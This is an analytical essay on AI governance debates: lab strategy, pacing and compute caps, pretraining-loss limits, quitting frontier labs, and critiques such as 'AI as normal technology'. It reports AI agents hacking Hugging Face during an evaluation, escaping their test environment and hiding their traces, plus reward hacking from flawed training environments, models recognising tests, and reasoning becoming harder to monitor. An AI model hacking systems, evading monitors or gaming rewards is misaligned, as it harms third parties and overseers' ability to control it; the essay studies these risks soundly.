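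But Zarkesh no longer finds Anthropic's net effect on the world easy to justify. The company has pushed the frontier forward and has helped Chinese developers through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. It has also pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see accelerating it as desirable.

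Zarkesh joined in October 2024 and so didn't witness the beginning, but Anthropic's 2023 essay is consistent with the story. The company wrote that it generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up the field. It also acknowledged that safety-motivated research could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology.

Andy Matuschak, in notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, objects that the essay never discusses the incentives of the company's founders, funders and staff, who would all face strong pressure to accelerate. He adds that it doesn't explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Zarkesh argues that if the case for staying ahead depends on rivals being worse, people at the company have a reason to keep thinking badly of them, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

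How much this matters depends partly on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks great if its approaches can solve alignment and what remains is mainly careful, competent execution. If alignment is much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for every lab.

### When a lead is worth the race

A careful lab that joins a race may speed it up, so it needs to gain something that makes up for the lost time. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes what might be such a gain, a lead that careful labs can use to pause. Alexander would prefer a global pause, called Plan A. If governments can't agree on one, the fallback is Plan C, in which the leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They "burn the lead" at the last moment, so that they can do alignment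 research with models on the brink of superintelligence.

Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Let the lead last $L$ months, and let one month of alignment research at that point be worth $p$ months of research today. If the careful lab's participation brought the finish forward by $T$ months, the trade gains research overall only when

$$pL > T.$$

With a six-month lead and $p = 3$, joining the race would be worth up to 18 months of acceleration. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up with a lead of less than one month, which would justify less than three months of acceleration at the same $p$.

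Nobody knows $p$ or $T$. Defenders of the frontier labs put $T$ low because many other developers don't believe in the risks and would race anyway. They would also object that the formula leaves out who finishes first. If the alternative winner would do no alignment research at all, even a short lead for a careful lab could be very valuable. But the formula also depends on the lab actually stopping at the point when it has the most to lose by doing so.

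### Learning what advanced AI will be like

A stronger version of the view is that capability research is good for alignment in itself, because it shows what kind of system people will have to align. Anthropic warns that researchers working from theory alone can spend years on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. The field's history makes this somewhat plausible. As chat models spread, theoretical work on agent foundations shrank to a tiny share of safety papers. Chat models gave researchers something to test, and few had planned their research around systems that learn from ordinary text.

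But information about future AI is useful only if people have time to act on it, and each capability advance leaves them less time. Much capability work also provides little such information. For example, a method that trains the same model at half the cost brings stronger systems closer without showing anyone how they will behave. And outside researchers learn much the same from a new type of model whichever company builds it, so a safety-minded group doesn't have to build it first.

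### Hardware that builds up during a pause

Altman's February 2023 essay also made what is often called the compute overhang argument for moving early. If governments stop frontier training while chips keep improving, developers can use all the improvement at once when the pause ends, and capability jumps. Without the pause, the same gain would have come in several steps, with models to study at each one. Altman therefore thought starting sooner made a slow and manageable transition more likely.

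The size of the jump depends on what drives growth in compute. If chips double in performance per dollar every two years, they improve eightfold during a six-year pause. Anthropic recalls that in the mid-2010s the compute used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year, far faster than chips were improving, so most of the growth must have come from spending. At that pace, developers get an eightfold increase in about 11 months. At fourfold a year, they need 18 months. The jump after a six-year pause would therefore equal perhaps a year or a year and a half of ordinary growth. Growth that sudden could still be dangerous, but the world would have had six years to prepare.

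The stock of chips may also grow more slowly during a pause, since fewer people would pay for new ones. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would break the momentum of investment and leave only Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips. wolajacy opposes a pause for this reason, fearing that superintelligence would then never come, but the point is also a good reply to the overhang argument.

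The argument looks even worse if developers want more chips in the meantime. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand chip-making, which would enlarge any later overhang. Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because researchers could keep finding them during a ban on large training runs, and a limit on chips wouldn't prevent those gains from accumulating. Governments could reduce both problems by letting training grow gradually after the pause.

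### Bengio's call to leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (8 October 2026) asks safety-minded staff to quit. He concedes that they have real reasons to stay, above all more information and resources than the public has. But he thinks their efforts are not slowing the race enough, and that safety sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects the claim that a particular company or country must win the race, because none of them is ready to safely build the systems they are racing to develop.

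Bengio writes partly from experience. He says he spent years playing down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he is offering an alternative. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build AI that is safe by design, and he wants people to join groups like it. When he wrote, LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. Critics doubt that a non-profit can match frontier systems quickly enough for its designs to matter.

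A month before, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which grew further when the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown. This suggests that resigning with a public warning can work, though the effect of the resignation is hard to separate from that of the lab heads' statements. Researchers can also speak out without leaving. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing a revolt led by elite researchers within their own companies.

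Alexander wrote the most discussed case against quitting. He argues against a position he calls SURA, which holds that companies, countries and employees should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" whatever anyone else does, and that even alignment staff should quit. He worries that this would remove the fallback if the race continues. The leading labs would need good alignment teams in the final months, but the people on those teams would already have left, and their leaving would have raised the chance of a global pause only slightly or not at all.

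Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that the fallback matters. But he thinks quitting while raising the alarm obviously works, and he expects, though he isn't certain, that reasonable versions of it would help the fallback too. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more basic objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He thinks Plan C amounts in practice to the same thing as openly nationalist calls for American dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys conclude that they should accelerate.

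*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes and disputes Alexander's answer, which is that his first choice is a mutual pause by everyone and his second is a pause among the most alignment-minded companies. So the two sides largely agree on what they would like to happen. They disagree about what to do if both kinds of pause fail, and about how much preparing for that failure makes it more likely.

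### One researcher and the whole field

Bengio addressed many people at once, but each of them decides alone, and the right choice for one person can differ from the right choice for the group. Suppose one of a lab's 60 safety researchers leaves, and the lab hires a replacement who is 90% as productive and wasn't doing alignment work before. The lab loses a tenth of a researcher's output. If the person who left is only half as productive outside, because they lack access to the best models, alignment work as a whole gains four tenths of a researcher's output.

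If all 60 leave in the same month, and the replacements the lab can find are only 40% as productive, the lab loses the equivalent of 36 researchers while the outside world gains 30. By this count, it is a bad idea for the whole group to leave, even though it was a good idea for one person. The count puts no value on the public alarm that 60 resignations would cause.

The same reasoning applies to capability researchers who say that somebody else would do their job anyway. If that is true, their staying does little harm but also little good, so they can't also claim that the lab needs their conscience. The character of the replacement matters most in jobs that depend on judgement, such as deciding whether a risk report is honest. Benton says many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they and their companies stop, but they risk taking part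 in enormous harm if they continue.

Benton chose to join METR, an outside evaluator, because he believes political support for restraint won't come while the public can't see what labs are doing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead joined a lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he announced his move from a large funder of safety research to a job helping to design Claude's character. He supports restraint on capability and takes the extinction risk seriously, but thought this job might be where he could do the most good. Both choices are reasonable if the two men have different skills, and Carlsmith's job hardly exists outside a lab.

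Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that such choices don't add up to a sensible division of people across the field. Funding, mentors and prestige all draw people towards working with the labs, and Douglas has heard of applicants who treat safety fellowships mainly as a fast route into a lab. Junior researchers also hold back their criticism of companies that might hire them. If Douglas is right, the next safety researcher would probably contribute more outside a lab than inside one, even if most of those already inside have good reasons to stay.

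## The case for slowing or stopping capability work

Whether alignment keeps ahead of capability depends on how fast each advances, and hiring more alignment researchers speeds up only alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he became convinced in recent months that investing in risk prevention isn't enough. He now thinks labs must also slow the growth of capability so that prevention can keep up.

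Suppose we could measure how capable a model can get before current alignment methods stop working on it, and that this limit is $L$ points above today's best model. If capability rises $c$ points a month and the limit rises more slowly, at $a$ points a month, capability catches up after

$$t = \frac{L}{c-a}$$

months. For $c$ there is a real figure. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's unreleased models went from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is about 3.5 points a month. The other two numbers have to be invented. With $L = 20$ and $a = 1$, capability catches up in 8 months. Doubling the speed of alignment work extends this to 13 months, and halving the speed of capability work extends it to 27.

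In this model, halving capability growth always leaves twice as much time as doubling alignment progress. People who want the two kinds of work to advance together would object that alignment research also slows without stronger models to study. If alignment progress halved too, capability would catch up in 16 months, which is still later than the 13 months gained by doubling alignment progress alone. But the model leaves out how hard each change is to make, and a lab can double its alignment team without anyone else's agreement.

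### Halting, pacing and selective limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, want governments to halt capability work. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose the goals those systems end up with. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could take control, so alignment methods tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a system able to defeat its makers. Because Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to have such methods soon, they want an international ban, with chips monitored to enforce it. Monitoring would apply above a very low threshold, around eight of the best chips of 2024.

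Much of this argument depends on developers having only one attempt. If failures come in small, recoverable steps, as OpenAI expects, developers can learn from them, and a ban would give up large benefits for little added safety. If the decisive failure comes without useful warnings, more alignment funding during a race would help much less, because researchers couldn't test the methods it paid for.

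In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* magazine objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

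Supporters of pacing would let capability work continue more slowly. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and turned that call into proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the risk of disaster depends heavily on how people build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of it.

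Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles Amodei wants in law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the labs with access similar to an employee's, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and general pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a required wait between finishing a new model and using it to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, reports that Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

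A wait between models limits how many times a year a new model can help build its successor, but not how much better each successor can be. The limit is about four times a year with a 90-day wait, six with 60 days, and 26 with 14 days. Anthropic produced stronger internal models in August, September and November, so its own 14-day rule lengthens a cycle of around six weeks by at most a third. The rule will matter more if automated research shortens the cycle to days.

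*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, from the research group Forethought, proposes a more selective approach. It applies Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to AI's own abilities. Forethought regards the ability to do AI research as the most dangerous one, because fully automated research could turn controllable systems into superintelligence very quickly. Under its proposal, an international project would have a monopoly on large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens, while companies could build everything else.

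Governments would meanwhile use grants, prizes and purchase guarantees to speed up AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and negotiating agreements. Such tools could help officials keep up with rapid change, which a blanket ban on frontier models wouldn't do. Forethought also expects less resistance from industry, since companies could still profit from advanced AI.

The abilities are hard to separate. A coding assistant that can repair a stranger's software can also do much of the engineering in an AI lab. Forethought acknowledges that others might adapt a permitted model to do prohibited work. It also relies on dangerous training runs being large and expensive, so that only a handful of companies need close supervision. Since then, Anthropic has revealed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.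 Laws in California and New York use that number to decide which models count as frontier models. Supervision based on that threshold would miss the frontier models below it, along with their dangerous abilities.

### A cap on compute for capability research

Dean and Larsen work out pacing as a step-by-step procedure. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Their plan has five steps:

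1. Each company logs every job on its chips, with who ran it, which chips it used and for how long.
2. The company converts the chip time to a common unit and sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work.
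4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.
5. The company moves compute out of capability research until the share is below an agreed cap.

Their example shows the same company before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
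| Classifiers that guard against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Under the plan, capability work, including the customer traffic that feeds into training, falls from 66% to 20% of total compute. Most of the freed compute goes to paying customers, which makes the plan much cheaper for the company than switching the chips off. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capability work.

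Their forecast assumes a tighter cap than the example, 15%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by one year an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. The extra year would be for negotiating something more durable, such as the international agreement that MIRI has drafted.

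A cap on capability research's share of compute also gets looser as companies buy more chips. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces capability compute by a factor of 4.4. If a company's total compute doubles every year, capability research will have as much compute as before in a little over two years, and revenue from the extra customers will have helped pay for the chips.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

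OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limiting what the chips produce. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. To measure how well it has learned, researchers give it $N$ tokens of text that it hasn't seen. If it assigned probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at step $i$, then

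$$\text{pretraining loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

Lower loss and perplexity are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the prediction losses of OpenAI's models on 22 November and argued that labs should use loss as a common measure. He thinks most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. A lab can measure loss before later training begins, and a perfect score is harder to reach than on a benchmark. The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

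Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. The unreleased model is 0.029 below Astra and needs to fall only another 0.032 to reach that range, so labs may have little time to agree on a limit above that range.

Pachocki proposes that developers commit to "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until people reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having one model read another's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki told reporters in September that this reasoning would keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

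A fixed delay ends whether or not researchers have learned anything, whereas Pachocki's limit would hold until they reached a research milestone. The limit therefore acts directly on alignment's lead over capability, but it would become close to a halt if the milestone never came.

Labs can't yet compare their models' losses directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. If two models both have an average loss of 1.2 per word, the one that uses 1.5 tokens per word has a loss of 0.8 per token, and the one that uses 2 has a loss of 0.6. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data. They also note that Pachocki doesn't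 name anyone to judge whether a lab has crossed the limit.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's losses too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that people must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

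One is that loss misses everything a model gains in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and training rewards success. OpenAI's own models show this clearly when Anthropic scores them on its capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capability but not a maximum. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three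 years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

A loss limit could still slow capability progress considerably. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held at the frontier, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially if a limit led labs to put all their effort into the remaining methods.

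Kaplan also objects that companies could easily make the number look worse. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a lab could let the loss rise without weakening the finished model. To get a worse score on a broad capability index, it would have to ship a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie. Larsen and colleagues share this worry and add that what counts as gaming may sometimes be unclear. They expect people to notice the worst cases and amend the standard.

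Kaplan objects that limiting only pretraining might make models less safe, because labs would use smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning, which gives flawed rewards more chance to cause reward hacking. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

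Anthropic also compared misaligned behaviour in four models that entered later training together. On a scale where lower is better, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. This result is suggestive, but it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its score.

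OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Nobody has shown that they will improve as fast as the models they monitor.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track three other things: a model's capability after all training, its success at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks automation and monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. These measure danger better than loss does, but most of them are available only once a lab has finished the model. Amodei's waiting period would help by giving evaluators time to test a new model before it works on the next one.

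Kaplan's figures are a stronger objection to a limit on loss alone than to Pachocki's proposal, which already included "other measurements". Larsen and colleagues share several of Kaplan's concerns, and suspect that today's pretrained models may already be good enough that later training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They still think a loss limit would be better than no limit, because labs could extend it once it existed.

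Larsen and colleagues worry more about an overhang of unused algorithms, which a rival could also steal, so they would limit algorithmic research on pretraining as well. They point out that almost every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem, and that it makes a slowdown harmful overall only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good.

### Whether rivals would slow down too

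A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Even if every American lab accepted a cap, Chinese developers could continue. They make the strongest open-weight models, which are some months behind the frontier. A one-year delay would be longer than that gap, so they could catch up if they kept going at full speed. They might slow down somewhat, because they learn from American models, but relying on that would be risky. This is a good reason to treat a domestic cap as a way to gain time for an international agreement.

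Agreement among American companies isn't assured either. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes how hard it will be to get all the frontier developers to agree on a method. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, which companies will need to earn back by staying ahead of competitors. President Trump has written "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and said he won't slow AI down.

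A lab takes less risk if it promises to stay under a limit only as long as its rivals do. This works if each lab can check that the others are complying. Forethought also suggests sharing the benefits of advanced AI with countries outside the project, so that they have less reason to race.

Companies could misreport under any of these schemes. Mills adds that labs now run thousands of partly autonomous agents, which makes real-time auditing very difficult, and that some people distrust evaluators with close ties to the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%. That is still far below 66%, so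 imperfect auditing can verify a large cut, though not a small one.

A halt looks easier to verify, because inspectors only need to confirm that nobody is training a powerful model. But the training runs needed to build one are getting smaller. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than $10^{26}$ operations in any single run. If algorithms keep improving, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, or governments would have to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares accept both measures, which most supporters of pacing would find extreme.

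### Who would gain and who would lose

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

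The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to some rules more than others. Compulsory audits take a larger share of a small company's budget than of OpenAI's. If every lab devotes the same 15% of its compute to capability research, the lab with the most chips keeps its lead. A common limit on loss, however, stops the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up. Forethought's international monopoly would concentrate the most power, though in a public body. Some of the strongest supporters of a slowdown also have no lab to protect. Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety in 2024 and now tells researchers who help scale AI that they "are doing something wrong".

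Delay would also harm people whom better AI would have helped. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and says that progress will still seem fast under pacing. Patients and scientists could keep using existing models, and in Dean and Larsen's example the share of compute serving customers more than doubles. But they would have to wait longer for stronger models, about a year longer under the compute cap and indefinitely under a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares accept an indefinite wait because they expect everyone to die without a ban.

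## The case against giving alignment priority

One objection to putting alignment before capability is that patients would have to wait longer for better medicine. Some critics think ordinary engineering, law and commercial pressure can handle the dangers of AI, and others think alignment researchers have chosen the wrong target. These objections start from different premises, so a good reply to one doesn't answer the others.

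### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but gradually and under human direction.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their argument to a causal chain. Developers build a model and turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. On this view, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so the speed of capability work matters much less than most alignment researchers think. To show how slow the later steps are, they point out that almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT,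 fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

For safety, they rely on AI control, which means preventing a system from doing serious harm whatever it is trying to do. A company could run the coding assistant without internet access, limit which files it can change, and have another model check its commands. The assistant might still write an empty export file, but it couldn't break into someone else's servers. In 2025 they wrote that control without alignment didn't "even seem particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthroughs.

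The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 doesn't fit this view well, because the agents did their damage during an internal evaluation, before any deployment, and OpenAI hadn't taken adequate precautions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now say that control is not a solved problem and needs serious investment.

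Opponents of giving alignment priority still think the incident supports their main point, because existing control methods would have prevented it. The agents were also bad at hiding their traces, so the public learned about their behaviour while the agents were still far from able to cause serious harm, and the reaction was fierce. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states. They object to the words "rogue" and "misaligned" because they draw attention away from what the company's managers decided.

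Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that an extra dollar probably does more good in control than in alignment. They would spend it on better control methods, on turning known methods into usable tools, and on changing companies so that staff use them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

I find the diagnosis of the incident convincing, but it undermines the claim that ordinary pressures are enough. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid a public scandal, and the methods to prevent one were available. The official inquiries began only after the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses misalignment and reward hacking as well as gaps in safeguards.

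A harder problem is that people caught these agents partly because the agents hid their tracks badly. As agents get better at hiding, we'd expect to see fewer incidents even if as many happen. Control also needs monitors, and when thousands of agents work at once, most monitors will be AI models. Somebody has to make sure those models report what they detect, which is alignment work. So control can reduce how much alignment a company needs, but probably not to zero.

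Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result makes the prediction look less plausible but doesn't refute it, because donors may not feel they are acting against their interests.

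The largest uncertainty is recursive self-improvement. The 2025 guide described the field as nowhere near it, but added in a footnote that the guide's whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried, because no milestone inside a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. That is a reasonable point about jobs, but it is less reassuring about safety, since the July agents did their damage from inside a lab.

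### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the danger is too distant for anyone to work on usefully. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and urged people to work out how to control AI much smarter than humans, LeCun replied that we would first need some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He has also compared AI with jet engines, which nobody could have made safe before inventing them. He doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level intelligence, and since 2022 has proposed systems that pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails. If he is right, engineers will make AI safe as they design it, and separate alignment work on language models now would be wasted.

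LeCun's comparison of AI with a cat is now a poor measure of general intelligence, because hundreds of AI agents have since hacked another company. He was mostly comparing their understanding of the physical world, where AI may well remain weak, but breaking into servers doesn't require that understanding.

The jet engine comparison has a similar weakness. Engineers could run an early engine to destruction on a test stand, whereas the OpenAI agents got out of their test environment. LeCun's design also needs someone to specify the objectives and guardrails correctly, which is hard even for a programmer who wants a single working export button.

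Most researchers don't share LeCun's lack of concern. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. These results make it hard to dismiss the worry as marketing by the labs, though a survey can't show how dangerous AI is.

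### Bostrom on the price of delay

Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002, partly to keep dangerous technologies from arriving too early. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that waiting too long for superintelligence could lead to more deaths than it prevents. He accepts that superintelligence might kill everyone, but he compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation. About 170,000 people already die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously.

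His simplest case makes four assumptions:

- Only people alive today count.
- Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left.
- If superintelligence goes well, it ends ageing, and everyone's yearly risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. That gives a life expectancy of $1/0.0007$, or roughly 1,400 years.
- If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

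Let $x$ be the chance that it goes badly. Launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 97\%.$$

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk under the same calculation would be 33%.

In practice people can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom models this as a trade-off between the falling risk from AI and the deaths that happen in the meantime. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose a fraction $m$ of people die each year before launch, and safety research reduces the risk of disaster $p$ at a rate of $k$ a year, so that after $t$ years it is $p_0e^{-kt}$. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by about $kp$. It also costs about $m(1-p)$, the share of people who die that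 year and would have survived a launch. The best moment comes when these are equal:

$$p^* = \frac{m}{m+k}.$$

With 40 years of remaining life, $m$ is 2.5%. Starting from a 50% risk of disaster, the best plans are:

| Yearly rate at which safety research reduces risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9 years | 20% |
| 25% | 7 years | 9% |
| 50% | 5 years | 5% |

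In Bostrom's fuller model, too, very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk so little, and very fast progress favours one because the risk soon becomes small. The best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. Discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens that delay, while assuming a better life after superintelligence shortens it.

He adds that safety research may go much faster once researchers have a system with artificial general intelligence (AGI) to study. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. This favours getting to AGI quickly and pausing before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best strategy in the model is to speed up enough to launch after 1.3 years. The pause would be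 most useful if developers kept testing the system and used the results to decide when to launch.

The model overstates the near-term death rate. Its constant 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths annually, but the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million, or less than 1% of the population. The rate will rise as the people now alive get older. But if we set $m$ to 1%, the best wait in the 10% row grows from 9 years to 17.

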